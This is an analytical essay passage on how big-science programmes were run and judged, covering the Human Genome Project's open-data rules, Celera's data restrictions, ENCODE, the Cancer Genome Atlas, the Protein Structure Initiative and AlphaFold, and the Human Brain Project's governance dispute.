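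The resulting Bermuda Principles asked large centres to put every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 base pairs online automatically, preferably within a day. A second meeting raised the threshold to 2,000. Finished sequence was to go to the public databases immediately. Daily release made it easier to check quality and harder for two centres to sequence the same region without noticing. It also stopped the large centres from exploiting their data before anyone else could see it.

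Patents were another reason. Companies had begun to claim fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, and a sequence is much harder to patent as new once it is public. The participants did not object to patents on real inventions, such as a drug or a test based on a gene, and the project's own laboratories obtained plenty of patents. But when Clinton and Tony Blair endorsed the rapid release of raw genome data in March 2000, many investors took it as an attack on all gene patents, and the NASDAQ biotechnology index had its second-largest daily fall up to then.

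Some people at the genome centres disliked the idea of releasing sequence within 24 hours. Olson, who favoured open data, said a laboratory needed longer than that to find out whether its machine was running properly. Venter and a colleague, Mark Adams, objected to imposing on every laboratory a practice that suited a few large ones. These worries were reasonable, and the project partly met them by labelling unfinished sequence as unfinished. Early release was also easier to justify because a wrong letter in a DNA database was unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas some alignment results could be risky to publish at all.

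The principles had no legal force, and most of the scientists who voted for them could not commit their governments. The funders enforced them instead. NIH and the Wellcome Trust, which together paid for 90% of the human sequencing, both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. NIH could not forbid patents, because the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 lets universities patent inventions made with public money, but it told grant holders that raw sequence was "inappropriate" for patenting and that it would monitor their patent filings.

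The project also gave centres a reason to release their data. A centre could reserve a region of the genome for itself, but from 1997 it could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released the year before. A centre that held back data could therefore claim less the next year. Waterston recalled that sequence that was not public "didn't count".

Other countries came under heavier pressure. The German research ministry had promised a group of drug companies three months of privileged access to its scientists' data. In March 1997 Collins and the Department of Energy's Patrinos wrote that a programme with such restrictions was not really part of the Human Genome Project. André Rosenthal, who led the German sequencing, threatened to refuse a grant of nearly DM20 million unless he could publish immediately. By early 1998 the ministry had exempted the sequencing groups. Japan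 received a similar letter that year over delays of up to six months. Japan never adopted a formal policy, but its funders let the scientists comply. China had to accept daily release before it could join in 1999.

In practice, centres often released data later than the 24-hour rule required. Some were still releasing data only every three months in 1997 because of technical problems, and Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that few could manage daily release, even among NIH's grant holders. But centres normally released data well before publication, which was probably the more important change.

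Open release helped a competitor, but it also let outsiders find mistakes. Several papers pointed out faults in the public draft, which Quackenbush takes as a sign of its superiority, since nobody could examine Celera's version so freely. Celera limited downloads to one million base pairs a week for each research group, at which rate copying the genome would take about 58 years. (Academics could also ask for a free DVD if they agreed not to redistribute the data or use it commercially.)

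### Genes that Celera sequenced first

The best evidence on the value of open data comes from the economist Williams, who compared what happened to genes that Celera sequenced first with what happened to others. Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, when its draft appeared. For up to two years afterwards, Celera's contract restricted the use of its data on any gene that was not yet in the public databases. Academics could use the data for non-commercial research, but anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. The restrictions on each gene ended when the public project sequenced it too, in 2002 or 2003.

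This applied to 1,682 genes, about 6% of the total. The simplest comparison is with 2,851 other genes that first became known in 2001 and were free from the start.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes sequenced in 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per gene since 2001 | 1.24 | 2.12 |
| At least tentative evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Firm evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
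| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps exaggerate the effect of the contract. The public project had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, so Celera's genes were less promising on average. When Williams adjusts for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in publications shrinks from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene, which is about 15% of the average for all genes. The adjusted gap is about 23% for diagnostic tests and 35% for tentative links to a trait or disease.

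A second test follows each gene over time instead of comparing different genes. Research on Celera's genes rose in the first year after they became free and stayed higher. A third test compares the 1,047 Celera genes that became free in 2002 with the 635 that became free in 2003. Earlier publications on a gene do not predict its group, so this is close to a natural experiment. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications per year, but years afterwards scientists still knew less about the genes freed in 2003. The results fit a simple model in which an extra year of restriction means a year of lost research that scientists never make up.

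Williams puts the overall fall in later research and products at 20 to 30%. Such a large effect is surprising, because the restriction was short and had an exemption for academics. Uncertainty about the terms may be part of the explanation. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the contract allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. Companies also had reason to hesitate, because they usually negotiated licences after paying for the research, when their bargaining position was weak.

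Science as a whole may have lost less than 20 to 30% of the work on Celera's genes, because some researchers may have switched to genes that were free to use. Williams also does not try to judge whether Celera's entry was good overall. A rough calculation suggests that it could have been. A fall of a quarter in research on 6% of genes is at most about 1.5% of research on all genes, which is a small loss if Celera brought the whole draft forward by a year or more. But the loss was small only because the public project carried on and made the genes free to use. If Congress had stopped the project in 1998, Celera's restrictions might have covered far more genes for much longer.

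The result does not extend to every kind of intellectual property. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or investment. One plausible reason is that a patent publishes the sequence, whereas Celera's contract restricted the data. If so, the lesson for funders is to insist on open data and worry less about patents.

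### Economic returns

The best-known estimate of the project's economic value comes from the Battelle Institute. According to Hood and Rowen, Battelle concluded that an investment of about $3.5 billion had returned about $800 billion, or nearly $230 for every dollar. They call this "a staggering return on investment".

The project probably returned much less than that. Economic-impact figures usually add up activity, such as an industry's sales and wages, without subtracting what would have happened anyway. The ratio also divides decades of activity by the cost of the first step, although companies and later research programmes spent a great deal more on turning the sequence into products. If Celera or someone else would have produced a genome sequence a few years later, the project's return is the value of having a better sequence sooner and free to use. That value could still be many times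 $3.5 billion, but it can't be worked out from the $800 billion figure.

The fall in the cost of sequencing is easier to trace. Quackenbush estimates that a second human genome would have cost about $100 million just after the draft appeared. By 2007 the cost was about $10 million, and by 2022 a laboratory could sequence one overnight for less than $1,000. Much of this fall came from new machines that companies introduced after the project ended. These machines read very short fragments, which researchers usually place by matching them to an existing human sequence, so the data would have been much less useful without the public reference sequence.

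### Which genes scientists studied, and what patients gained

The publication counts that Williams collected suggest that research stayed very uneven across genes even after scientists had a complete list of them. From 2001 to 2009 the average gene had about two publications linking it to a trait or disease, but the median gene had none and the most popular had 231. About 70% of the genes used in diagnostic tests by 2009 already had more than ten such publications before 2001. The counts come from a curated database that leaves out much of the literature, so they may overstate the neglect. Still, in the first decade the sequence seems to have helped most with genes that scientists already had reasons to study.

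The genome sequence brought real medical benefits, but they were slower to arrive and much smaller than politicians had promised. At the announcement in June 2000, Clinton said that humankind was "on the verge of gaining immense new power to heal". Thirteen years later, Hood and Rowen cited more than 70 genes with variants that affect how people process drugs, and hundreds of disease-causing variants whose effects doctors can prevent. Doctors could also match some cancer drugs to the mutations in a patient's tumour.

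Common diseases proved much harder, because they usually involve many genes that each have a small effect. Researchers have reported more than 50,000 links between single-letter variants and human traits, but most of the variants explain very little. In one large analysis that Quackenbush cites, 97 variants accounted for 2.7% of the variation in body mass index. For height, 697 variants explained about 20% of the variation, and 9,500 variants explained 29%.

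Scientists who spoke to Tech Brew in 2025 gave a similar assessment. Gene Robinson of the University of Illinois saw progress on cancer and on diseases caused by a single gene, but less than expected on complex ones. Peter Donnelly, an emeritus professor at Oxford, admitted that "we've overstated the impact" on health for many years. He now expects a very large effect within five to ten years as doctors get better at predicting common diseases, but he runs a genomics company and so has a commercial interest in that forecast.

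## Genomics consortia after 2003: ENCODE, the Cancer Genome Atlas and the Protein Structure Initiative

The genome project gave NIH a successful way to organise biology, with a shared target, a few large centres, peer-reviewed awards and public data. Guyer, Wetterstrand and Peterson recall in *Unsung Contributors to the Human Genome Project* that the planners of 1988 also wanted every part of the project to have quantitative goals. That feature was easy to lose in copying. NIH went on to use much the same form for three problems where "finished" is harder to define: which parts of the genome do anything, which mutations matter in cancer, and what shapes proteins take.

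### ENCODE and the 80% claim

ENCODE, the Encyclopedia of DNA Elements, set out in 2003 to find every functional part of the human genome. Protein-coding DNA makes up only 1 to 2% of the genome, and biologists knew that some of the rest contained switches that turn genes on and off. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that had led the genome project, funded research groups through competitive grants. By 2012 it had put in $288 million, with about $40 million going to a pilot on 1% of the genome, $123 million to the full-scale project and $125 million to related technology and studies of other species.

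The groups ran standard tests on human cells to find which stretches of DNA a cell copies into RNA, a related molecule that carries genetic instructions, as well as where proteins attach to the DNA and where it is packed loosely enough for them to reach it. In September 2012 the consortium published results from 147 types of cell and announced that 80% of the genome has a biochemical function. Many newspapers reported the death of "junk DNA", meaning DNA that does nothing useful.

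The figure rested on a generous definition, which counted a stretch of DNA as functional if it gave a reproducible signal in any of the tests in at least one type of cell. The consortium's main paper also gives figures for stricter definitions. Leaving out copying into RNA and the broadest marks on DNA packaging cuts the share to 44%. Counting only DNA that is loosely packed or has a protein attached gives 19%, and the most conservative count, which includes only the precise spots that proteins appear to touch, gives 8.5%. Ewan Birney, who led the analysis, wrote on his blog that the consortium used the bigger number because it conveyed the impact of the work to a wider audience. Alvin Weinberg had worried in 1961 that big science would come to choose its standards this way.

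Dan Graur of the University of Houston and colleagues attacked the claim that 80% of the human genome is functional in an unusually rude 2013 paper. They argued that a part of an organism has a function only if natural selection preserves it for what it does. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. By the estimates they used, selection preserves less than 10% of the human genome. If 80% were functional, at least 70% of the genome would have to do something useful even though no mutation in it was ever harmful, which is hard to believe.

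Sean Eddy, a computational biologist, thought the data were valuable and the headline was a mistake. His main complaint was that ENCODE had no control, so nobody could tell how much of the 80% was noise. Proteins attach to short patterns of letters, which turn up by chance in any long piece of DNA, and cells copy some DNA into RNA by accident. Eddy proposed a thought experiment: put a few million letters of random DNA into a human cell and run the same tests on it. He expected much of it to look functional.

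The consortium replied in 2014 in a paper led by Manolis Kellis of MIT. Kellis and colleagues distinguished three kinds of evidence that DNA is functional. Genetic evidence shows what goes wrong when a piece of DNA changes, evolutionary evidence shows what selection has preserved, and biochemical evidence shows activity in a cell. Each kind has limits. For instance, selection is hard to detect in DNA that became useful only recently, and biochemical activity may make no difference to the organism. The researchers concluded that the public maps were far more important than any estimate of how much of the genome is functional.

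That is probably right, but it is a different claim of success from the one made in 2012. The genome project's testable accuracy target left little room for such a change. ENCODE could report anything from 8.5% to 80% from the same data, and later set the percentage aside, without having missed a goal. Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. NHGRI could have prevented much of it by fixing the definition, and paying for something like Eddy's control, before the results came in. (An alignment programme that wrote its own test for an "aligned" model would have the same freedom.)

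### A catalogue of cancer mutations

The Cancer Genome Atlas had a clearer unit of work. Cancer comes from changes in DNA, and the atlas compared tumours with healthy tissue to list the mutations in each type of cancer. The National Cancer Institute and NHGRI ran it jointly, starting with a three-year, $100 million pilot announced in NHGRI's *NIH Launches Comprehensive Effort to Explore Cancer Genomics* (2005). The two institutes split the cost equally and in 2009 promised to map at least 20 cancers over the next five years, according to NIH's *Quick Facts*. The first two of those years were to cost $275 million, of which $175 million came from the government's economic stimulus, according to NHGRI's *President Announces Major Recovery Act Funding for The Cancer Genome Atlas Project*. The atlas eventually covered 33 cancers.

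A catalogue can be complete and still be of little use to patients. The best evidence on this point is *Charted Territory* (Kao, 2023), an economics study that examines whether cancer maps changed what drug companies did. It covers 168 large mapping projects published between 2004 and 2016, including those from the Cancer Genome Atlas, universities and research institutes.

Kao started with 627 genes linked to cancer and 80 cancer sites, such as the ovary or the prostate, and kept the 30,223 gene–cancer pairs that had appeared together in at least two publications before 2004. For each pair and each year, Kao recorded whether anyone began a phase II trial, the first major test of whether a drug works. Kao compared genes within the same cancer. Comparing mapped cancers with unmapped ones would have been misleading, because the atlas favoured cancers with plenty of available tumours, which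 are also bigger markets. About nine in ten of the mapping projects read every gene, so their scientists could not choose genes they already thought promising.

The test was whether trials became more common after a project revealed a mutation in a gene, compared with genes in the same cancer that had no known mutation. The two groups of genes had followed similar trends before the disclosures.

| Phase II trials | Rise in the yearly chance of a trial (percentage points) | Relative rise |
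|---|---|---|
| All trials | 1.13 | 46% |
| Publicly funded | 0.37 (not statistically significant) | 27% |
| Company-funded | 0.94 | 66% |
| Company-funded, after a "driver" mutation | 4.50 | 154% |
| Company-funded, after a "passenger" mutation | 0.51 | 38% |
| Company-funded, new uses of existing drugs | 0.63 | 64% |
| Company-funded, novel drugs | 0.33 | 64% |
| Companies with little earlier sequencing research | 0.63 | 51% |
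| Companies with a lot of it | 0.25 | 89% |

The 66% increase is a rise from about 1.4% to 2.4% a year, which is small in absolute terms. Still, companies responded far more to driver mutations, which probably help a tumour grow, than to passenger mutations, which are probably harmless. This suggests they were using the information in the maps, not just following a fashion for genetics.

Kao also concludes that the maps especially helped companies with drugs they had already tested for another disease, and companies with little sequencing data of their own. Both findings hold when gains are measured in percentage points, but in relative terms previously tested and new drugs gained equally, and companies that already had a lot of data gained more.

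Trials also do not always lead to treatments. In a sample of 165 trials, those on genes with a known driver mutation were 18 percentage points more likely to report a good result, but this is only a correlation. Kao could not observe extra drug approvals directly, so Kao estimated them by applying historical success rates to the extra trials. The estimate was about four additional approvals, worth between $2.7 billion and $4.1 billion, compared with a cost of $2.2 billion for the mapping.

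The cost in this comparison is uncertain. Kao assumed that each of the 168 projects cost $12.9 million, the atlas's average per cancer, which he calculated from the sums announced for the pilot and the first two years of the expansion. NIH had not yet settled the budget for the other three years, so the atlas probably cost more. If the average were a quarter higher, the lower estimate of the benefit would no longer cover the cost. But some of the smaller projects may have cost less than the atlas's average, and the calculation leaves out any gain in patients' health.

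There is fairly good evidence that public maps of cancer led companies to run more trials, but much less that a central programme was the best way to make the maps, because Kao's estimate pools the Cancer Genome Atlas with maps from other institutions.

### Protein structures by the thousand

A protein is a chain of small units called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Genes specify the order of the amino acids, but in 2000 nobody could reliably work out the shape from that order, and finding it by experiment was slow. That year the National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), another part of NIH, launched the Protein Structure Initiative. Its advisers, according to a progress report (NIGMS, 2007), said the aim was to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences.

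Because determining every protein structure by experiment was not feasible, the plan was to sort proteins into families with similar sequences and determine the structure of at least one member of each family by experiment. Computers would then model the structures of the other members, a step called homology modelling.

NIGMS first funded nine pilot centres, then in 2005 moved to a network built around four large production centres. The awards gave NIH staff and outside advisers more influence than an ordinary grant would have, but the directors of the four large centres and their informatics heads still chose most of the proteins. The centres had to spend 70% of their effort on a joint list, 15% on proteins that outsiders nominated and 15% on their own themes.

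The first phase of the Protein Structure Initiative cost $341 million and the second was expected to cost $425 million, according to NIGMS's *Report of the Protein Structure Initiative Assessment Panel*. Scientific American's 2013 news report *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* puts spending at about $70 million a year, which would be roughly $1 billion over the programme's 15 years.

The initiative did well by its own measures. The cost of a structure fell to $138,000 in the last year of the pilot and $94,000 the year after. The large centres agreed to determine 3,000 structures in the second phase, and the programme seems to have exceeded that by several hundred. The PSI Structural Biology Knowledgebase (2017) gives a final count of 6,920 structures, 5,472 of them distinct. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* (Michalska and Joachimiak, 2021) gives a total of more than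 9,400. But the 12 centres that its table lists as funded by the initiative deposited only 6,886 between them, so 6,920 is more likely to be right.

### The review of 2007

Halfway through the Protein Structure Initiative, NIGMS asked nine scientists to assess it. They praised how it operated but rejected much of its purpose. The centres had built an automated production line that few people had been sure was possible, and 71% of the protein chains they solved were unlike any already known, compared with 16% for everyone outside the four large centres. Even biologists who opposed the initiative valued its new technology, much of which had spread to other laboratories.

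The panel's first objection was that the work had no end. One recent analysis had sorted known proteins into about 300,000 clusters. Roughly 10,000 of these contained a protein of known structure, and the initiative had supplied the structures for about 15% of those, or half a percent of all clusters. The number of protein families also kept growing as scientists sequenced more genomes. The genome project didn't have this problem because the human genome has a fixed length.

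The panel also thought the comparison with genome sequencing was misleading. A gene's sequence is informative by itself because it specifies a protein. But a protein usually works by joining other proteins, binding small molecules or changing shape, and an isolated structure shows little of this. The centres chose proteins because they were new and easy to process, and the committee that selected them had no cell biologists or geneticists. The resulting structures were "by and large divorced from biological function".

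Few biologists used the results, either. The centres put their structures into the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, but most biologists did not search it and would not have known how to interpret what they found. Seven years into the programme, a website meant to help them was only just starting. The panel concluded that the large centres, at nearly $100,000 a structure, were not worth the money.

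Jeremy Berg, the director of NIGMS, disputed some of this. He wrote that most of the new protein families were tiny and most new sequences fell into existing families, so targeting large families could still cover a great deal. He also said that about 35% of the structures belonged to proteins with experimentally established functions, and another 45% to proteins with functions suggested by computer analysis. The 45% figure is weaker evidence than the 35% figure, and neither measures demand for the structures.

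In 2010 the Protein Structure Initiative shifted its centres to proteins that biologists considered important. Three years later NIGMS announced it would close the programme. NIH's budget had just fallen by 5%, and more than 80% of grant applications were failing. The institute's new director, Jon Lorsch, wanted to give priority to research that scientists proposed themselves. Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer at Brandeis University, told Scientific American that the same money could have supported a few hundred investigators, who would probably have found more relevant proteins. "Put a stake through its heart," he said. Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, complained that the closure came just as the new phase was becoming productive.

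Around 1990, some of NIH's advisers worried that large genome centres would be hard to shut down, because centres in other fields had outlived their usefulness. The Protein Structure Initiative partly supports their concern, because NIGMS did not end it until eight years after its own panel had advised against continuing in the same form.

### AlphaFold and the problem of judging early

In late 2020 AlphaFold, a program from Google's DeepMind, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as experiments can measure them. Its public database now covers more than 214 million sequences, according to *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database in 2024*. This is very nearly what the initiative's advisers had asked for, which was that the structures of most proteins be available from their sequences. But AlphaFold came from a company, five years after the initiative ended, and used a method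 that was not in the initiative's plan.

AlphaFold learned from structures in the Protein Data Bank, which by then held more than 170,000, according to *Structural biology*, a review of the field. Some scientists think this is a reason to judge the bulk programmes more favourably. In *The evolution of structural genomics*, Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) argue that deep learning depended directly on the archive's broad coverage of protein shapes, which these programmes had set out to provide. They conclude that critics of Protein 3000, Japan's equivalent, judged it "too hastily". Michalska and Joachimiak also credit bulk structures with greatly improving predictions. Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the archive during Protein 3000, and Joachimiak presented the American centres' work to the 2007 panel, so both have reason to favour this view.

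The initiative's 6,920 structures were about 4% of the archive's 170,000, and all the bulk programmes in the world together supplied about 8%. Much of the rest came from the ordinary grant-funded work that Petsko preferred. But counting structures understates the initiative's contribution, because a program learns less from the hundredth version of a familiar protein than from a new shape. In 2007 the initiative accounted for about 15% of the protein clusters with a known structure, and in the first year of its second phase the large centres produced about 40% of the world's new unique structures. Individual laboratories would probably not have filled these gaps as quickly, since most kept returning to well-studied protein families.

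AlphaFold may not have needed the extra variety. Researchers retrained OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold, on a random sample of about 10,000 protein chains, less than 8% of the usual training data. Early in training, it was about as accurate as a version trained on all of them. A random sample still contains a wide range of shapes, including some from the bulk programmes, so the experiment doesn't show what would have happened without those. But it suggests that the archive held more data than AlphaFold needed, and that AlphaFold would probably have worked nearly as well, and arrived at about the same time, without the initiative.

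The 2007 panel therefore deserves more credit than its later critics give it. It saw no compelling evidence that more new structures would decisively improve homology modelling, and it noted that the initiative had spent only a small fraction of its money on computing. It recommended more work on predicting structures by computer, which is where the breakthrough came. It missed that a structure with no known use in 2007 might be useful later for a reason nobody could foresee.

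In a smaller example, Standley was trying around 2008 to work out what a human protein called Zc3h12a did. One of the few structures it resembled, even weakly, was that of a bacterial protein of unknown function, which no biologist choosing "interesting" proteins would have picked. Standley and colleagues attribute that structure to Protein 3000. The match suggested that Zc3h12a cuts up RNA, and experiments confirmed it. Zc3h12a turned out to be essential for regulating immune cells.

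Stories like these are hard to use in a funding decision. Supporters of any disappointing programme can say that its benefits are still to come, and nobody collects stories about the thousands of structures that have never helped anyone. A billion dollars of ordinary grants would have had unplanned benefits too. Early verdicts should be tentative because benefits may come late, but that does not favour large programmes over small ones.

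The Protein Structure Initiative's history does favour keeping results in a form that people outside the project can use. The initiative required its centres to release their structures quickly, and the archive stored them in the same format as other structures, so DeepMind could train on all of them regardless of who had funded them. The initiative's own website for biologists, which the panel had wanted from the start, closed its database to the public in July 2017.

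## The Human Brain Project: a simulated brain promised in ten years

The Human Brain Project set out to simulate a whole human brain on a supercomputer. It ran from October 2013 to September 2023, involved about 500 scientists and cost €607 million, most of it from the European Union. It was never clear how to judge whether the project was halfway to its goal, whereas a centre in the Protein Structure Initiative could count its finished structures. The scientists did not produce the simulation. The project's main legacy is EBRAINS, an online platform that offers neuroscientists data, software and computing power.

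### The promise and the prize

Henry Markram was a respected experimenter long before he became known for promising a simulated brain. In 1994 he was the first to record from two living neurons at once, which let him study how synapses, the connections between neurons, strengthen or weaken. In 2005 he founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL). It used an IBM supercomputer to simulate a cortical column from a rat, a block of about 100,000 neurons that many researchers regard as a working unit of the brain.

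In a 2009 TED talk, Markram proposed to do the same for the 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses of a human brain. "We can do it within 10 years," he told the audience, adding that the model might be conscious. Stefan Theil's article in Scientific American lists benefits Markram suggested over the years, including new drugs, fewer animal experiments, a better understanding of Alzheimer's disease and robots with some intelligence. Going from 100,000 neurons to 86 billion is an 860,000-fold increase, so the team would have had to double the size of the simulation about every six months for ten years.

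In 2009 the European Commission's digital technology department, worried that Europe was falling behind the United States in computing, began planning a competition for "flagship" projects that would each receive about €1 billion over ten years. Six proposals reached the final, and in January 2013 the Commission announced two winners, the Human Brain Project and the Graphene Flagship.

A jury of 25 experts from different fields, including at least one neuroscientist, made the choice. The Commission never published their names, to protect them from "repercussions" in their working and private lives. That is a fair concern, since anyone who turns down a billion-euro proposal will make enemies. But secrecy also meant that outsiders could not check the jurors for conflicts of interest, or ask how so few neuroscientists could judge whether the plan was feasible.

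Competitions for very large grants reward exaggeration. Christoph Ebell, who became the project's executive director after its troubles began, told Theil that someone in a meeting asks for a more exciting draft, the next draft promises more, and soon even the scientists are repeating the promises. An applicant who exaggerates in an ordinary grant proposal has to get past reviewers who know the field, but most of this jury did not know the field. A billion euros is also hard to justify with a modest aim. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, doubts that the project would have won "without some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal attached to it".

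People who know Markram think he was sincere. Even if six teams all make honest mistakes about what they can do in ten years, a jury that rewards ambition will tend to pick one that was too optimistic.

### What a copy of the brain would explain

Many neuroscientists thought a detailed simulation would explain little even if it worked. They compared it to copying a computer atom by atom, which would reveal almost nothing about its software. A scientist with a perfect simulated brain would still have to work out what its 86 billion neurons were doing when it remembered a face or made a decision.

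A simulated brain would be much easier to study than a real one, because researchers could record every neuron, switch any of them off and repeat the same experiment. In *Brain in the Shell*, the philosophers Haueis and Slaby describe such virtual experiments as central to the project's plans. But the experiments are useful only if the simulation behaves like a real brain in conditions nobody has checked, and building a simulation that does so takes a great deal of data.

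The project's leaders held that earlier research had already produced most of the data they needed. They planned to collect some more from mice and humans, search existing studies for general principles, and use these to predict the rest. Most neuroscientists disagreed. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, pointed out that nobody had a detailed connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, to guide the simulation. Laboratories also had no common format for combining data they had collected under different conditions. Above all, the project had no specific biological hypotheses for the simulation to test. (The genome project had faced similar hostility, they added, but its goals were well defined.)

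The missing data mattered because a large model is easy to fit to a small amount of evidence. Even with only one number per synapse, for its strength, a model of the human brain would need 100 trillion numbers, almost none of which anyone has measured. Modellers could reproduce the available recordings with countless different sets of numbers. Most of the resulting models would be wrong about everything else, and their fit to the recordings would not show which ones.

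The critics were right about the timetable. The Commission later asked five scientists to assess the whole project, and their report, *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), was very favourable. But they wrote that supercomputers typically need several minutes to simulate one second of activity in a large network of individual cells. At five minutes per second, simulating an hour of learning would take twelve and a half days. Some of the project's models therefore treat whole populations of neurons as single units, which needs far less computing. The panel also noted that the project's virtual brains could not yet represent processes such as cognition.

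One of the most detailed products is a map of CA1, a brain region important for memory. The map contains about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses, roughly 0.006% of the neurons and 0.04% of the synapses in Markram's proposal.

### Who controlled the money

Many neuroscientists, including Frégnac and Laurent, joined despite their doubts. The two joined because Europe seemed unlikely to offer that much money again and they trusted that everyone would work out the details together. Much therefore depended on who made the decisions.

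Markram led the project with two other executives, Richard Frackowiak and the physicist Karlheinz Meier. Two of the three were on the faculty of EPFL, which also coordinated the project. Mediators later found that the three executives controlled the board of directors, and through it the distribution of money among 112 institutions. The board's decisions benefited projects belonging to Markram and several other board members. Markram also reported to the advisory boards and was a member of all of them.

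Some overlap is hard to avoid, since the best people to lead a project usually want to work on it too. Normally someone independent decides what they receive, but the Commission did not insist on this. Frégnac and Laurent noted that grants of a few tens of thousands of euros usually come with stricter oversight. They also thought an organisation with experience of projects this large, such as the European Space Agency, should run it. Frackowiak had called the project "a CERN for the brain", but CERN's members share large instruments built to test particular hypotheses, and the brain project had no equivalent.

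Markram dismissed complaints about transparency as "entirely groundless" in Nature's July 2014 news report *Row hits flagship brain plan*. Thomas Skordas, who headed the flagship programme at the Commission, said officials monitored the projects closely and could intervene. According to Theil, however, the Commission mentioned no governance problems until after scientists had protested in public.

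Francis Collins was also a strong leader in the genome project's final years, but he depended on partners with their own money and experts. The brain project's main funder handed nearly all the decisions to one small group.

But the executives depended on other scientists for money. The Commission planned to pay only about half of the €1 billion. Researchers across Europe were to raise the rest from national agencies and other funders, and the project's management would then decide which of their "partnering projects" could join. The supplement to Frégnac and Laurent's article calls this half of the budget "entirely hypothetical". This arrangement gave the managers a say over money they had not raised, but other scientists could refuse to take part.

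### The revolt of 2014

Planning for the second phase began in January 2014, three months after the launch. At the end of May the three executives decided to drop several parts of the project, including cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces things like memory, emotion and decisions. Stanislas Dehaene, a leading French neuroscientist who ran that part, withdrew on 30 May. The executives' decision removed 18 laboratories. The new plan also ended research on monkeys and other non-human primates, and limited most experimental work to human brain imaging and atlases.

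Markram later described this as a dispute over funding, and said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision". But the cut damaged the science as well as the relationships. Testing a simulated brain requires comparing its behaviour with that of real brains, and the departing laboratories studied behaviour. In a passage quoted by the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, the mediators wrote that without these researchers the project could not properly integrate and validate different approaches to simulating the brain.

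On 7 July 2014, 154 scientists sent the Commission a letter of protest, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014). They asked for an open review of the project's science and management before the Commission renewed its funding. According to Nature, they also wanted the Commission to name the reviewers and put some of them on a steering committee that would make sure the project followed their advice. If that was impossible, they wanted the money to go to individual researchers, perhaps through the European Research Council, which funds basic science. Until then they would not apply for partnering projects and would urge colleagues to do the same.

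The letter had more than 500 signatures within three days, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), more than 750 by September and eventually more than 800. Signing a letter takes little effort, and many signatories could have hoped to gain if the Commission had moved the money to individual grants. The threatened boycott was harder to dismiss, because partnering projects were supposed to bring in half the budget and much of the data. The timing also helped the critics, because the Commission was about to review the second phase and they could ask it to withhold money it had not yet committed.

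The project's advisory boards tried to calm the dispute by proposing elections for the executive committee, with terms of no more than three years, and a chair who did not lead a subproject. Markram accepted the proposals. Zachary Mainen, a neuroscientist in Lisbon who had helped organise the letter, thought they were not enough, because the project still would not represent neuroscientists at large.

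### The mediators' report

In September 2014 the project's board of directors set up a mediation led by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany. The committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. At least one member, Peter Dayan of University College London, had signed the letter, so the committee was not entirely neutral. Still, all but two members agreed on a 53-page report that supported the critics on almost every point.

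The World Economic Forum's *What will we learn from the Human Brain Project* (2015) quotes the mediators calling the idea "visionary", though they also found it too ambitious. They wanted fewer long-term objectives, all concrete and achievable in the time available. They recommended several complementary models at different scales instead of a single simulation built up from cells. They also wanted cognitive neuroscience back in the project, open competitions for outside researchers, and more honest public statements about the project's purpose.

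The board had already voted on 26 February 2015 to disband the three-person executive, and a governing board of 22 members took over. Pipa and colleagues date the mediators' report to 15 March 2014, but the correct year is 2015, since they also write that the mediation began in September 2014 in response to the July letter. Physics Today's *Changes on the horizon for Europe's Human Brain Project* (2015), dated 10 March, says the final report was awaiting the board's approval, and Research Professional News gives 19 March as the publication date. The Human Brain Project (2015) gave the same wrong year in slides for its funders in September 2015, so the panel may have taken the date from the project's own material.

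Those slides also show how favourably a project can describe its own reviews. The Commission published a separate review in early March 2015. According to the slides, it was positive and rated the project as a good one that had met many of its goals. Grant, in *Human Brain Project Reviewed*, summarised the same review as an order to "reform or die".

### The other winner

The Graphene Flagship avoided this kind of trouble. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden loosely coordinated an open network of universities and companies in 23 countries. All the subproject leaders sat on the executive board, so no small group could cut a subproject without facing its leader.

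Comparing the two flagships can't show whether better governance would have saved the brain project, because the graphene project also had an easier kind of goal, developing uses for a known material. The brain project itself offers a little evidence. In July 2014 Meier told Nature that its computing and robotics researchers were happy, although they worked under the same three executives as the neuroscientists. He suggested that biologists were perhaps less used to large projects than physicists. If he was right that his colleagues were happy, poor governance did most damage where people disagreed about the science. But Meier was one of the three executives, so he was not an impartial source.

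The graphene project shows that an applicant could win a billion euros without promising anything as extravagant as a simulated brain. That money may still have been poorly spent, because a project can avoid controversy and achieve little.

### From simulated brain to data platform

The new managers made every group in the consortium, including Markram's, reapply for funding every two years. They brought back cognitive neuroscience through an open competition and narrowed it to four topics. They also set up projects in which scientists and engineers designed tools together. For 2016 to 2018, the core project had €89 million and 116 institutions in 19 countries, according to slides from the Human Brain Project (2017).

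The project recovered slowly. In Science|Business' *Scientists await details of reform of the controversial Human Brain Project* (September 2015), Mainen said things had moved in the right direction but "may not go far enough". Six computing platforms opened in March 2016, covering subjects such as brain simulation and robotics, but at first they had little connection to each other. The senior management changed several times between 2016 and 2020.

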